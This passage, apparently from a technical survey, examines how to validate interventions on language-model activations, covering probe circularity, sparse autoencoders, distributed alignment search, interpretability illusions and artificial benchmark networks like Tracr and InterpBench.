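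The format of a task can also be a confound. *Causality ≠ Invariance* (2026) examines function vectors, which represent a task a model has learned from examples in its prompt and causally drive its performance. Vectors extracted from open-ended questions are nearly at right angles to those extracted from multiple-choice questions about the same concept. If both the intervention and the validation probe come from multiple-choice questions, their agreement may not extend to other formats.

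In other cases, the steering favors one answer regardless of the input. *Evaluating the Semantic Specificity of Representation Steering in Language Models* (2026) reports that steering meant to repair a model's reasoning often does this. It proposes testing the intervention on rules the model already applies correctly, where a general bias toward one answer should cause new errors.

Gradient-based edits raise a different problem. The fast gradient sign method (FGSM) can reverse a probe's output without changing any entry of the activation much. It comes from research on adversarial examples, such as images altered slightly to make a classifier mislabel them. FGSM shifts every entry by the same small amount, ε, up or down, whichever moves the probe's output toward the target. Suppose a linear probe has 1,000 weights, each either 0.05 or −0.05. At ε = 0.112, the strength in the table above,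 FGSM raises the score by 1,000 × 0.05 × 0.112 = 5.6. Shifts of the same size with random signs would typically move it by only about 0.18.

Training the validation probe separately only partly protects it from being misled, because adversarial images made for one classifier often mislead others trained for the same task. In the BERT results, FGSM's completeness was 0.89, but the gradient-based methods needed strengths beyond those in the table to reduce BERT's accuracy on verbs as much as AlterRep did. The edits may have partly misled the validation probe, or they may have only partly changed the subject's number.

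A validation probe can also underestimate an intervention's effect. INLP and AlterRep used the same classifiers, yet INLP's completeness was only 0.33, so the validation probe still gave one of the two values a probability of about 84% on average. Canby and colleagues point out that no English sentence has a subject without a number, so the probe was never trained on anything like an erased activation. Its confident output may therefore reflect how it extrapolates rather than information left in the activation.

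### Double dipping and the experimenters' regress

Neuroscientists met a related problem in brain imaging. Functional magnetic resonance imaging (fMRI) typically measures activity at around 100,000 points in the brain, and researchers often select the points that respond to their experiment before analyzing them further. In *Circular analysis in systems neuroscience*, Kriegeskorte, Simmons and colleagues (2009) warn against "double dipping", which means using the same data for selection and analysis. Double dipping distorts the results unless they would be independent of the selection if there were no real effect. The researchers found that 57 of 134 fMRI papers published in five leading journals in 2008 contained at least one analysis that lacked this independence.

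The distortion can be large. In one demonstration, researchers used all the data to select points in brain scans, then trained a classifier on half the data to tell which of two tasks a person was doing. Accuracy on the other half was above 90%, but it was just as high when they replaced the scans with random numbers. After they corrected the selection, accuracy on the task fell to chance for both the random numbers and the real scans. The classifier could still tell from the real scans which kind of object the person was looking at about 75% of the time, so that finding was real.

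They recommend using separate data for selection and testing, or selecting by a statistic that is independent of the one being tested. For example, someone studying the difference between responses to two stimuli might select points by their average response to both, though even this doesn't guarantee independence.

The same caution applies when researchers try many layers and steering strengths and report the combination with the highest completeness. Canby and colleagues used the same reliability score to choose each method's strength and to report its performance, but with about 305,000 test sentences, chance can have contributed very little.

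New data doesn't fix self-scoring, because the score rises by *a*|*w*| for every sentence. *Circular and unified analysis in network neuroscience* (2023) distinguishes circular analyses of noise from circular analyses of knowledge, where a seemingly new result only repeats what the field already knew. Self-scoring is closer to the second kind. The paper calls a summary of existing knowledge a benchmark model. For steering, the benchmark is the rise calculated by arithmetic, *a*|*u*| cos θ, and a linear probe applied to the steered activation will always match that benchmark exactly. To learn how the model responds, researchers have to measure after it has processed the change.

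The experimenters' regress, which Harry Collins described for physics, is about whether an instrument can be trusted at all. As Franklin (1999) explains Collins's argument in *How to Avoid the Experimenters' Regress*, a correct result is one that a good apparatus produces, and a good apparatus is one that produces the correct result. When physicists first searched for gravitational waves, nobody knew whether detectable waves were reaching Earth, so a detection could not show that the detector worked. Similarly, if nobody knows whether an edit made the subject plural, a probe output of "plural" can't show that the probe works on edited activations.

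One answer is to calibrate the instrument by testing it on a substitute signal of known size. Perovic (2017), in *Experimenter's regress argument, empiricism, and the calibration of the Large Hadron Collider*, describes the dispute over whether calibration can validate a result. Collins holds that it cannot do so alone, and that only agreement reached outside the experiment ends the circle. Franklin replies that calibration lets physicists validate results independently of how they interpret them.

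The validation probe's 99.4% accuracy is a calibration in this sense. It is convincing for ordinary activations, but less convincing for edited ones the more unusual the edit makes them. A researcher who wants a closer substitute can use an artificial system, where the variable's value is known even after an edit.

### Which kinds of independence matter most

A validation probe can differ from the intervention in several ways, and each protects against different errors. The table orders them from the least protection to the most:

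| What differs | What it can expose | What can still go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Training data | Chance patterns in one sample | Confounds and adversarial edits |
| Method, such as linear or nonlinear | Edits that exploit one kind of classifier | Confounds in the labels |
| Layer and position | Changes that the model does not carry forward | Confounds that the model also carries forward |
| Source of the labels | Confounds such as spelling or format | Variables that the model represents but does not use |

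In experiments on BERT, Canby and colleagues replaced their nonlinear validation probes with linear ones. Both linear erasure methods then had higher completeness and lower selectivity, and AlterRep's selectivity also fell. The methods ranked in the same order, but their scores depended partly on whether the probe had the same form as the intervention.

Probing a later layer at the same position is a weaker check than it seems. A vector added at layer 10 stays in the residual stream unless something cancels it, so a probe at layer 20 could show the rise from the first table even if no layer in between responded to the vector. Probing at another position, such as the verb's, is better because a change there shows that the model has moved information forward.

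Labels from another source rank highest because the other precautions all leave a shared confound in place. If the labels don't separate number from spelling, then new sentences, a nonlinear probe and a later position may all lead to the same wrong conclusion. Irregular plurals are an easy way to get different labels for number. It is much less clear how to get them for a variable like confidence.

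### Sparse autoencoders as the check

An SAE learns its directions (or features) without labels, but this doesn't solve the label problem, because someone labels them afterwards. It computes how active a direction is by taking a weighted sum of the activation's entries, adding a constant and typically replacing negative results with zero. In effect, an SAE is a collection of thousands of linear probes.

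*Evaluate Bias without Manual Test Sets* (2025) used an SAE to measure a steering effect that barely showed in the output. In one example, the model's text already mentioned "service" before steering. Steering toward that concept left the text similar but raised the proportion of service-related SAE features from 4.41% to 15.91%. The paper concludes that steering can shift activations toward a concept even when the text doesn't change. But if the SAE reads the steered activation directly, each feature's weighted sum rises by *a*|*u*| cos θ, as any other linear probe's score would. The increase then mainly shows that the features' weights point roughly the same way as the steering vector.

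In *Behavior Is Not Representation*, Shukla (2026) applied a stricter test. If a steering vector encodes a concept, the SAE's decomposition of the vector should contain the feature for that concept. Shukla tested 950 concepts with four steering methods at five layers of Gemma-2-2B-IT. For every combination of method and layer, the right feature was among the top 20 for at most 0.4% of concepts (about four). Picking 20 of the dictionary's 16,384 features at random would include the right one 0.12% of the time, and no combination was significantly better than that after correction for multiple tests.

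The vectors that Shukla trained by gradient descent changed behavior the most, although they were nearly at right angles to the concepts' sparse autoencoder (SAE) features. Vectors from analytical methods seemed to match some SAE features, but mostly ones for formatting and syntax. Shukla therefore proposes structural specificity testing, which accepts a match between a vector and a concept's features only if it is stronger than expected by chance.

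The fault could lie with the steering vectors or with the SAE. Mayne, Yang and Mahdi (2024), in *Can sparse autoencoders be used to decompose and interpret steering vectors?*, give strong reasons to suspect the SAE. They decomposed a steering vector for corrigibility (willingness to accept correction) in Gemma 2 2B, and a vector of zeros. Four of the top five features were the same, and the most active one had a value of 95.04 for the steering vector and 89.06 for the zeros. Steering vectors are much shorter than ordinary activations, so the SAE's built-in constants dominate the result. Lengthening the vector doesn't solve this, because the constants offset components that nearly all activations share. Steering vectors lack those components because they are made by subtracting one set of activations from another.

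SAEs also can't represent negative amounts. Of the features that were active on the prompts used to make the corrigibility vector, 51.2% were more active on the prompts without the trait, so the vector should reduce them, but the SAE gives them a value of zero. Worse, a reduction in one feature can look like an increase in another that points the opposite way.

If Shukla's decompositions suffered from these problems, recovery would be near chance even for perfect steering vectors. To help test this, a researcher could run a positive control by adding a known feature's direction to ordinary activations at a typical steering strength and checking whether the decomposition method recovers it. If the method recovers that direction but still fails on steering vectors, the problem more likely lies in the vectors. Mayne and colleagues suggest decomposing the two sets of activations separately and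 then subtracting the results, which allows negative values and gives the SAE only ordinary inputs. *Disentangling Steering Vectors* (2026) instead trains SAEs on steering vectors.

The feature labels may also be wrong. *Steering grids for sparse-autoencoder features* (2026) argues that a label based on the texts where a feature is most active can describe when the feature is active but not what steering with it does. Shukla's result is therefore good evidence against assuming that an effective steering vector contains the feature with the matching label, but much weaker evidence that the vector fails to encode the concept.

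### What a probe can decode and what the model uses

A probe that decodes the right variable may still respond to parts of the activation that the model doesn't use. *What Do Sparse Autoencoder Feature Discovery Scores Identify?* (Guo, Li and Chen, 2026) gives a minimal example in which two entries of an activation are always equal, but the output depends only on the second. A probe that uses the first entry predicts the output perfectly and suggests that adding 1 to that entry will raise the output by 1, when in fact it has no effect. A validation probe that also used the first entry would indicate that the intervention had worked, while one that used the second would show no change.

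They also removed single SAE features in four language models and compared two ways of predicting whether the probability of the answer would rise or fall. Where the removal had any effect, gradients predicted the direction correctly in 91–97% of cases and probes in 17–35%. The probes did worse than chance partly because they covered only the final position. When a feature was active only at earlier positions, the probe predicted no change, which counted as an error.

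Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026), in *Decodability is Not Causality*, tested the distinction on a probe for truth. They told Gemma-2-9B-Instruct to give wrong answers about whether factual statements were true. They ranked 16,384 SAE features by how closely each aligned with the probe's weights, and again by how strongly the model's preference for "True" over "False" responded to it. Only 12 features were in the top 100 of both rankings, though fewer than one would be expected by chance.

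Removing 16 features that ranked high on both lists changed the model's answer for 13% of statements. Removing 16 that ranked high only for the probe changed 6%, and removing 16 random features changed 1%. But removing the probe-only features shifted the probe's own score by 24%, while removing the shared ones shifted it by 5%, so anyone who judged these two interventions by the probe would have ranked them in the wrong order. The probe's direction did affect the model's answers, since removing it entirely changed 18% of them.

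The study covers mainly one model, one layer and one task. Its comparison also favors the shared features, because Tiwari and colleagues chose them partly by their influence on the same answers they then measured. When they ranked the features on half of the statements and removed them on the other half, the shared features changed 12.2% of answers and the probe-only features 8.5%. Influence on the answers can't fully explain the shared features' larger effect, because the 16 features that ranked highest on influence alone changed only 5.4%.

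## Interventions fitted to the effect by which they are judged

Because a probe can respond to information that a model doesn't use, researchers often judge an intervention by the model's output when the output reveals the variable. For the subject's number, they can look for a part of the activation that changes "locks" to "lock" when replaced. But if they selected that part because it has this effect, its success is unsurprising. This check is still less circular than scoring an intervention with the probe used to create it, because the network has to process the change before the output can differ. However, the output may differ even if the intervention didn't change the subject's number.

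### How distributed alignment search works

Geiger, Wu and colleagues (2023), in *Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations*, introduced the search for a rotation described earlier, distributed alignment search (DAS). It starts from an algorithm that contains the hidden variable and then works as follows:

1. Choose two inputs, a base and a source, and compute what the algorithm would output for the base if the variable had its value from the source.
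2. Run the network on both inputs and rotate the two activations with the same matrix.
3. Copy the first few coordinates of the rotated source activation into the rotated base activation, undo the rotation, and let the network finish its run.
4. Adjust the rotation to make the algorithm's output more probable, leaving the network's weights alone, and repeat with other pairs.

Researchers score the rotation by its interchange intervention accuracy (IIA), the share of swaps that succeed. They choose how many coordinates to copy, although a later version of the method in *Interpretability at Scale* (2023) learns this number too.

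A small network shows why the rotation matters. It receives two inputs, each 0 or 1, and has to output "true" only if both are 1. Its first hidden unit computes 0.94 times the first input minus 0.34 times the second, and its second computes 0.34 times the first plus 0.94 times the second. The network outputs "true" if the two units add up to more than 1.8.

Suppose the base is (0, 1) and the source is (1, 1). An algorithm that stores the two inputs separately outputs "true" after we copy the first input from the source. If we copy the first hidden unit instead, the sum is 0.60 + 0.94 = 1.54 and the network outputs "false". But the hidden units are the inputs rotated by 20 degrees. If we undo that rotation, copy the first coordinate and reapply it, the units are 0.60 and 1.28, which sum to 1.88, so the network outputs "true". With this rotation, IIA is 100%.

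According to *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (2025), a perfect score for all variables means that every possible intervention has the same effect in the algorithm and in the network. In practice, researchers test a sample of swaps and compare only the outputs, so they can get a perfect score and still be wrong about the variable.

Geiger and colleagues found such a case in a BERT model they trained to judge whether one sentence implies another when the two differ in a single word, such as "taxi" and "car". DAS found a subspace with 100% IIA for the variable "the first word implies the second". They then trained a second rotation inside that subspace and could swap the identity of a single word with up to 98% IIA. So the subspace held the two words, from which the relation follows, rather than a separate representation of the relation. In the terms used earlier, the patch was complete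 but not selective. The same test on a network that compares pairs of objects gave 50–51%, about chance, so this network does seem to represent whether two objects are equal.

They also ran DAS on untrained networks with random weights. In small networks, it couldn't raise IIA above chance. IIA did go up when the hidden layer was orders of magnitude larger than the 16-entry input, because a search over more directions is more likely to find one that works by accident.

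### A direction made of two unrelated parts

Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, describe one way a fitted patch can mislead. Their simplest example is a network that copies a number *x* to its output. Its activation is (*x*, 0, *x*), and its output is the third entry plus twice the second.

The first entry is called causally disconnected because it differs between inputs but has no influence on the output. The second is called dormant because it would influence the output but is always zero. Only the third carries the number from input to output.

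Suppose the base is *x* = 1 and the source is *x* = 5, with activations (1, 0, 1) and (5, 0, 5). Copying the third entry changes the output from 1 to 5, as it should. Patching along the direction (1, 1, 0)/√2, which combines the two entries that play no part in the computation, produces the same output. The activations' projections onto this direction differ by 4/√2, so the patch adds (2, 2, 0) to the base activation and gives (3, 2, 1), for which the output is 2 × 2 + 1 = 5.

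The patch works because the difference in the first entry determines how far the activation moves, and part of that movement goes into the second entry, where it affects the output. The second entry is zero on every ordinary input. Makelov and colleagues call this an interpretability illusion.

They then looked for the same pattern in GPT-2 Small, a language model with 12 layers. The model reads a sentence about Mary and John going to a store, which stops just before naming the person John gave a bottle of milk to. The correct next word is "Mary". Earlier research had worked out much of the mechanism. Attention heads (separate units within a layer's attention) in layers 7 and 8 write information about the position of the repeated name into the residual stream at the last word. Other heads in layers 9 to 11, called name movers, use this information to copy the other name.

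The multilayer perceptron (MLP) of layer 8 lies between them. It is the part of the layer that works on information already at the position, and the earlier research had found no significant contribution from it. The MLP computes 3,072 hidden values and multiplies them by a matrix to get the 768 numbers it adds to the residual stream, so at least 2,304 dimensions of its hidden activation can't affect anything later.

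Makelov and colleagues used DAS to learn one direction for the name's position in this MLP and another in the residual stream after layer 8. They measured how much patching along each direction reduced the model's preference for the right name, defined as the difference between the two names' scores. A 100% reduction removes the preference, and a larger reduction means the model on average prefers the wrong name.

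| What the patch replaces | Reduction in preference | Answers flipped |
|---|---|---|
| Whole MLP activation | −8% | 0.0% |
| Learned direction in the MLP | 46.7% | 4.2% |
| The same direction without its disconnected part | 13.5% | 0.2% |
| Whole residual stream | 123.6% | 54.8% |
| Learned direction in the residual stream | 140.7% | 74.8% |
| The same direction without the part that the name movers don't read | 127.5% | 63.1% |

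The MLP direction failed several tests. Patching the whole MLP activation, which includes everything along that direction, slightly strengthened the right answer. Removing the disconnected part of the direction eliminated most of the effect, though it should make no difference if the direction is genuine. The disconnected part also separated the two name orders much more clearly than the part that reaches the output did. With random matrices in place of the MLP's weights, the team found a direction with a stronger effect, so such directions don't depend on what the MLP has learned.

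Overfitting doesn't explain the result, because the test sentences used new names, objects, places and templates. Makelov and colleagues expect misleading directions in most MLPs between a component that writes a variable and one that reads it. If they are right, DAS could find a "number of the subject" direction in several layers that do nothing with the number.

The evidence for the residual-stream direction was much stronger. It had a cosine of 0.78 with the direction that most strongly shifts the name movers' attention from one name to the other, compared with about 0.03 for random vectors. About 91% of its length lay in the 192 dimensions that these heads read, and the heads known to write the position wrote along this residual-stream direction.

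Another reason to trust the residual stream more is that everything earlier layers pass on at that position goes through it, whereas information can bypass an MLP. Makelov and colleagues therefore recommend searching at such bottlenecks. But most of their other checks relied on knowing which heads write and read the variable, which is unknown for most hidden variables.

### The dispute over the illusion

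Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), including all five researchers who developed DAS, argue in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments* that these directions reflect how networks represent information and that calling them illusions is a mistake.

Their main technical objection is that a genuine direction can fail the removal test. In the network that copies a number, the third entry corresponds to the direction (0, 0, 1). Removing the part of it that can't affect the output leaves (0, 0.4, 0.2). Patching with this vector gives an output of 1.8 instead of 5, so only 20% of the effect remains.

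This figure depends on the vector's length, which is only about 0.45. Makelov and colleagues define patching with a direction of length 1. If we rescale the vector to that length, the output is 5 again and the genuine direction passes the removal test. Wu and colleagues write that rescaling would make the loss larger, but by their own definition it removes the loss. The misleading direction also passes after rescaling, so the removal test can't distinguish the two in this network. Both pass because the output depends on the activation only through the direction (0, 2, 1), and the remainder of either vector lies along it.

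Makelov and colleagues concede that the distinction is artificial in such a small network, where a change of coordinates can make the misleading direction play the role of the third entry. In a real transformer, such a change would have to mix MLP activations with the residual stream. They think explanations should respect the boundaries between these components because they have different functions. The removal test is also more informative in GPT-2, where the MLP has 768 outputs instead of one and the two learned directions gave clearly different results.

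The second objection is that the MLP patch flipped only 4.2% of answers. Wu and colleagues read this as a failure to find anything, since they have seen an IIA of around 85% in other work with DAS. They add that the reduction in preference can mislead. If a model gives the right name a probability of 0.505 and a patch lowers it to 0.5025, the preference falls by about 50% although nothing of interest has happened. That is true, but GPT-2's preference was much stronger. Its average score difference was about 3.5, or odds of 33 to 1, and a 46.7% reduction would lower them to roughly 6 to 1. Three components with such an effect would be enough to change the answer.

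Their criticism of another experiment by Makelov and colleagues is more damaging. That experiment used DAS to make GPT-2 XL place the Eiffel Tower in Rome by patching in an activation from a sentence about the Colosseum. Makelov and colleagues trained and tested each direction on the same single pair of facts. Such a direction may only make the model give the source's answer, and it need not work for any other fact.

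When Wu and colleagues repeated the name experiment, DAS reached an IIA of 70% in the residual stream and 4% in the MLP. The two teams therefore agree on where the position information is, but disagree about what to call an effect that appears only under a patch. For checking whether an intervention changed the variable the model uses, the name matters less than the fact that ordinary inputs don't produce this effect through the MLP.

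### Switching on a silent unit

A patch doesn't have to come from a search to have this problem. Grant and colleagues built a small network in which the average difference between two classes is enough. The network takes an activation (*a*, *b*, *c*, *d*) and computes three hidden units:

- unit 1 is 0.75*a* + 0.25*b* + 0.5*d* − 0.5;
- unit 2 is *b* − 0.5;
- unit 3 is *a* + *b* − *c* − *d*.

Negative results become zero, and the network assigns the input to class A if the sum of the units is positive. Each class has two natural activations. Subtracting the average for B from the average for A gives (0.5, 0.5, 0, −0.5), and the patch adds this vector to the activations of class B.

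| Input | Activation | Unit 1 | Unit 2 | Unit 3 | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, first | (1, 0, 1, 0) | 0.25 | 0 | 0 | 0.25 |
| A, second | (0, 1, 1, 0) | 0 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 |
| B, first | (0, 0, 1, 0) | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| B, second | (0, 0, 1, 1) | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| B, first, patched | (0.5, 0.5, 1, −0.5) | 0 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| B, second, patched | (0.5, 0.5, 1, 0.5) | 0.25 | 0 | 0 | 0.25 |

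The network now classifies both patched inputs as class A, but for the first one it does so through unit 3, which is inactive for every natural input. From the classifications alone, a researcher would conclude that the patch works.

Grant and colleagues found that the class no longer flips if they first move the patched activation to the nearest point between the two natural activations of class A. They take this to confirm that the unnatural activation caused the flip. The evidence is weaker than it looks, because the same step also undoes the flip of the second input, which never used unit 3. In both cases the nearest point is (0.5, 0.5, 1, 0), the average of class A's two natural activations, and the network doesn't assign that point to class A.

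The silent unit can also change the output in another context. Grant and colleagues extended the network with a third class, C, and a number *t* that stands for the context. Class A's score is now unit 1 plus unit 2 plus half of unit 3, class B's is always 0.25, and class C's is unit 3 + *t* − 1. For the first patched input, A and B both score 0.25, and ties go to A because it comes first in the list. If *t* is 0, C scores −0.5 and the patch looks successful. If *t* is 1, C scores 0.5 and wins, although no natural input would be classified as C unless *t* were above 1.25. The patch has therefore also made a dormant change, one that has no effect in the contexts tested but has one in others.

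### How far patches move activations from their natural range

Patches easily produce activations that a network never produces by itself. Suppose the natural activations of a class fill a circle of radius 1 centered on the origin. Taking the first coordinate from (1, 0) and the second from (0, 1) gives (1, 1), which is 1.41 from the center and outside the circle. Grant and colleagues proved that among convex shapes, only boxes aligned with the coordinate axes avoid this problem.

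They also measured the displacement in real language models for three common methods: adding an average difference, replacing an activation with its SAE reconstruction, and DAS. They used the earth mover's distance, the smallest average distance that one set of activations must move to coincide with another. All three methods displaced activations by more than the distance between two sets of natural activations.

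This alone doesn't make the methods invalid. For example, a displacement that lies entirely in the behavioral null space doesn't change the output. How much a displacement matters depends on the claim being made. It can be harmless to a claim about the output and still undermine a claim about how the network computes that output.

To reduce the displacement, Grant and colleagues added a second loss, the counterfactual latent loss, to DAS training. For every swap, they average natural activations in which the variables have the values that the patched activation is supposed to have. The loss penalizes differences in position or direction between the patched activation and this average.

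With a small weight on this loss, DAS kept its IIA on a language model with 7 billion parameters, and the activations it produced moved closer to natural ones. On artificial data with two known variables, training on a version of the new loss alone reduced the earth mover's distance from 0.032 to 0.007, with an IIA above 99% in both cases. The smaller distance is expected, because the loss more or less rewards it.

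A more informative test used rotations trained on one group of classes and applied to another, and the new loss gave a higher IIA than ordinary DAS. Across 30 training runs, differences in distance accounted for 73% of the variation in IIA on the new classes. However, the runs also differed in which loss they used, so distance may not have caused that variation.

The method requires natural activations that researchers can already label with the right values. Such labels are hard to get for a hidden variable like confidence.

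### When a part has more effect than the whole

Patches found by DAS often change the output more than replacing the entire activation does. Tanyel and Ayvaz (2026) show in *Whose Effect Is It?* that this excess comes largely from the way DAS is trained, so it does not establish that DAS has isolated the variable from whatever interferes with it.

Let Δ be the difference between the source activation and the base activation, and let *w* be the gradient of the model's preference for the source's answer. To first order, whole-state patching changes this preference by *w*·Δ, and patching along a direction *d* of length 1 changes it by (*w*·*d*)(*d*·Δ). If we split the activation into perpendicular directions, the effects of patching along each one add up to *w*·Δ. Patching along one direction can therefore raise the preference more than whole-state patching only if the effects of patching along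 the remaining directions add up to a negative number.

In two dimensions, let Δ = (1, 0) and *w* = (1, 1), so patching the whole state has an effect of 1. Patching along the direction halfway between them, (0.92, 0.38), has an effect of 1.31 × 0.92 = 1.21, and patching along the perpendicular direction has an effect of −0.21. The first patch moves the activation by (0.85, 0.35), so it also changes the second entry, which is the same for both inputs. Adding the perpendicular patch would undo that change. The larger effect thus comes from a movement that the inputs don't cause, and patching along (1, 0), the difference between the two inputs' activations, has an effect of only 1.

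The excess can be much larger in a language model. Tanyel and Ayvaz changed a movie review given to Qwen2.5-0.5B from positive to negative. Whole-state patching at the final activation has exactly the same effect as replacing the review, because the model computes its next-word scores from that activation. With this effect set to 1, the direction found by DAS had an effect of about 3, so the rest of the activation must have an effect of about −2.

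They repeated the comparison in fourteen models with 124 million to 32 billion parameters, on tasks from six published sources. With its usual training objective, DAS had a larger effect than whole-state patching in 1,103 of 1,168 combinations of model and task. The median for each model was between 1.64 and 3.00 times the whole-state effect. When the two sentences differed only in whether the subject was singular or plural, DAS still had the larger effect in all 84 combinations, so a second difference between the sentences can't explain the result.

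The usual objective, cross-entropy, rewards further increases in the probability of the source's answer, even after the effect has passed that of the whole activation. Tanyel and Ayvaz replaced it with a squared error that is smallest when the two effects are equal. Starting from the same directions, DAS then produced effects that differed from the whole activation's by a median of 3.0%. This is strong evidence that the objective determines the size of the effect. It doesn't show that the new directions represent the variable better, since a direction trained to have a certain effect will tend to have it.

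Inside the network, DAS also had a significantly larger effect than whole-state patching at 16,489 of 18,221 combinations of layer and sentence region in the six smallest models. At 4,300 of them, DAS changed the output although whole-state patching had no significant positive effect, alone or in combination with another region. Most of these effects were small, with a median of 4% of the effect of replacing the whole input.

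Much of the DAS direction's excess effect came from changes in attention. At the second sentiment word of the movie review, "cherished", patching the whole activation at layer 10 had an effect of 0.10, while patching only the DAS direction had an effect of 0.86. When Tanyel and Ayvaz held all later attention at its values from the unpatched run, the DAS direction's effect fell to 0.09. Patching the direction had mainly made the last word attend more to "cherished", which patching the whole activation does not do.

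They recommend three steps for anyone who reports the effect of a learned direction:

1. Measure the effect of whole-state patching at the same place, alone or together with one other region of the sentence, whichever gives the larger effect.
2. Report the ratio of the learned effect to this one. If it is clearly above 1, attribute the excess to the training objective and don't count it as stronger evidence about that place.
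3. If whole-state patching has no effect above zero but the learned direction does, don't conclude that the model uses the variable there.

In every case, they also repeat the patch with attention held fixed. Applied to the movie review, the check gives these results, in multiples of the effect of replacing the whole input:

| Place | Learned direction | Whole state | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| "sweet", layer 2 | 0.31 | 0.50 | 0.62 |
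| "sweet", layer 8 | 0.53 | 0.54 | 0.97 |
| "cherished", layer 10 | 0.86 | 0.10 | 8.5 |
| "I", layer 16 | 0.05 | about 0 | none |
| Final activation | 2.98 | 1 | 2.98 |

Scoring by IIA can hide the excess, because a patch that already gets every answer right can't score higher by pushing the output further. The check can also change which method scores higher on a benchmark. In CausalGym, which compares methods on 29 tasks, the median score for DAS is two to three times that for whole-state patching. When each method's score on a control task with arbitrary labels is subtracted, DAS has the higher median only in the two smallest of nine models.

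But a normal ratio doesn't prove that a direction is right. In the network that copies a number, the misleading direction has the same effect as the whole activation, so its ratio is 1. Conversely, the residual-stream direction that Makelov and colleagues validated in GPT-2 reduced the preference by 140.7%, compared with 123.6% for the whole residual stream. By this check, the difference would come from training, but there is still other evidence for that direction. The comparison shows how much of an effect the model produces by itself at that place, but other tests are needed to identify the variable responsible.

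### What this means for variables without a readout

DAS needs an output to train on. To use it for the sentence "the boy with the keys opened the door", a researcher would have to train the direction on present-tense sentences and then apply it to this one. Any mistake in the direction would carry over, and the past-tense verb couldn't reveal it.

Whole-state patching is still possible, because it only requires a second text in which the variable has a different value. The researcher could replace the activation at "boy" with the one at "boys" and record how the activations at later words change, then do the same with the learned direction. If the learned direction changes a later measure of number far more than the whole activation does, or changes it where the whole activation has no effect, the excess probably comes from the direction's training. Tanyel and Ayvaz compare only the model's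 preference between two answers, so their results don't show how well this extension works. The whole activation also carries other differences between the texts, so it can serve as a reference for the size of an effect but not for its selectivity.

Researchers can also measure divergence without an output by comparing the patched activation with natural activations from sentences about several boys. A large distance is a reason for caution, but a small distance doesn't show that the patch changed the right variable.

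Testing in several contexts is most useful when the contexts reveal the variable in different ways. New words aren't enough, since the misleading MLP direction in GPT-2 kept its effect with new names and templates. For a direction trained on the choice between "lock" and "locks", a sentence that continues with "himself" or "themselves" is a harder test, because raising the score of a plural verb won't produce the right pronoun unless the change also affects whatever the model uses to choose pronouns.

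## Tests on artificial systems whose variables are known

Researchers can build a system in which they know every variable and where the network stores it. They can then calculate what the activation should be after a correct intervention and compare it, entry by entry, with the activation the intervention produced. This comparison measures completeness and selectivity without a validation probe, even for changes that don't affect the output.

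### A program compiled into a transformer

*Tracr* (Lindner, Kramár and colleagues, 2023) presents a compiler that translates a short program into the weights of a transformer. Steps that work on one position at a time become MLPs, and steps that move information between positions become attention heads. The compiler gives each variable its own directions in the residual stream, at right angles to those of all other variables, and reserves them for that variable in every layer.

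One of their programs computes, at every position, what fraction of the letters so far are "x". It sets a variable, is_x, to 1 where the letter is "x" and to 0 elsewhere, then averages is_x over all positions up to the current one. The residual stream has 14 entries: one for is_x, one for the result, and 12 for the input, such as which letter is at which position.

Suppose the input is "x a c x" and we want to change is_x at "a" from 0 to 1. The program determines what should happen:

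| | x | a | c | x |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| is_x before | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Result before | 1 | 1/2 | 1/3 | 1/2 |
| is_x after | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Result after | 1 | 1 | 2/3 | 3/4 |

Right after the intervention, the is_x entry at "a" should be 1 and the other 13 entries should be the same as before. We can hold three interventions against this standard, all made just after the layer that computes is_x:

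- Adding 1 to the is_x entry produces exactly the correct state.
- Whole-state patching from the input "x x c x" also sets is_x to 1, but the entries for the letter now encode "x" instead of "a". No later layer uses those entries, so the results are the same as for the first intervention. Only the known state shows that the patch was not selective.
- Adding 1 to the entry for the letter "x" leaves is_x at 0 and changes no result. A probe for is_x might still indicate success, because the two entries are equal on ordinary inputs.

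Compiled networks look very different from trained ones, so Lindner and colleagues tried to make them more realistic. They trained a matrix that compresses the residual stream into fewer dimensions and kept all other weights fixed. The program above worked about as well with 6 dimensions as with 14.

A network compiled from a program that sorts numbers kept nearly perfect accuracy after compression, but the average cosine similarity between its layer outputs and the original ones was only about 0.8. The original network stored each number's target position as a list of zeros with a single 1. The compressed network apparently stored it as one quantity that grows with the position, even though the training penalized differences in the layer outputs. Researchers who judged an edit of the compressed network by the original labels could mark a correct edit as wrong, so they have to check that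 the labels still apply after training has changed a network.

### Networks trained to follow a known circuit

Another approach is to train a network from the start to compute its answer in a prescribed way. Interchange intervention training uses the same kind of swaps as DAS, but adjusts the network's weights instead of a rotation.

This training has a loophole. Suppose the algorithm computes 3*x* + 2, and the network adds up three components, A = 3*x* + 2, B = *x* and C = −*x*. Only A is supposed to carry the variable. For *x* = 1, the network correctly outputs 5 + 1 − 1 = 5. Swapping in A from a run with *x* = 5 gives 17 + 1 − 1 = 17, which is also correct. But swapping in B from that run gives 5 + 5 − 1 = 9, when the output should have stayed at 5 because B doesn't correspond to any variable in the algorithm. The training never swaps B, so it doesn't penalize this error.

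Gupta, Arcuschin and colleagues (2024), in *INTERPBENCH*, close the loophole by also swapping the components that should play no role and penalizing any change in the output. They used this stricter training to build 86 small transformers, 85 from Tracr programs and one for completing sentences about Mary and John. They trained their 16 main models until every swap in the validation data had the right effect, whether the component was inside or outside the prescribed circuit. The models' weights were also distributed much more like those of an ordinarily trained network than the weights Tracr produces.

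A perfect score on swaps is weak evidence here, because the training optimized for that score. Gupta and colleagues therefore tried other interventions. Replacing a component's activation with its average had an effect only inside the circuit, as it should, but replacing it with zero sometimes had an effect outside the circuit too. They note that this may mean the circuits are not entirely true, but also that many researchers consider zeroing unreliable. The training allows components outside the circuit to contribute a constant, which zeroing would remove.

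A more basic limitation of these networks is that Gupta and colleagues assigned each variable to a whole attention head or MLP, so they know which component carries it but not along which direction. This is enough to test whether patching a component has the right effect, but not to test a steering vector or a direction found by DAS. The paper lists networks with known subspaces as future work.

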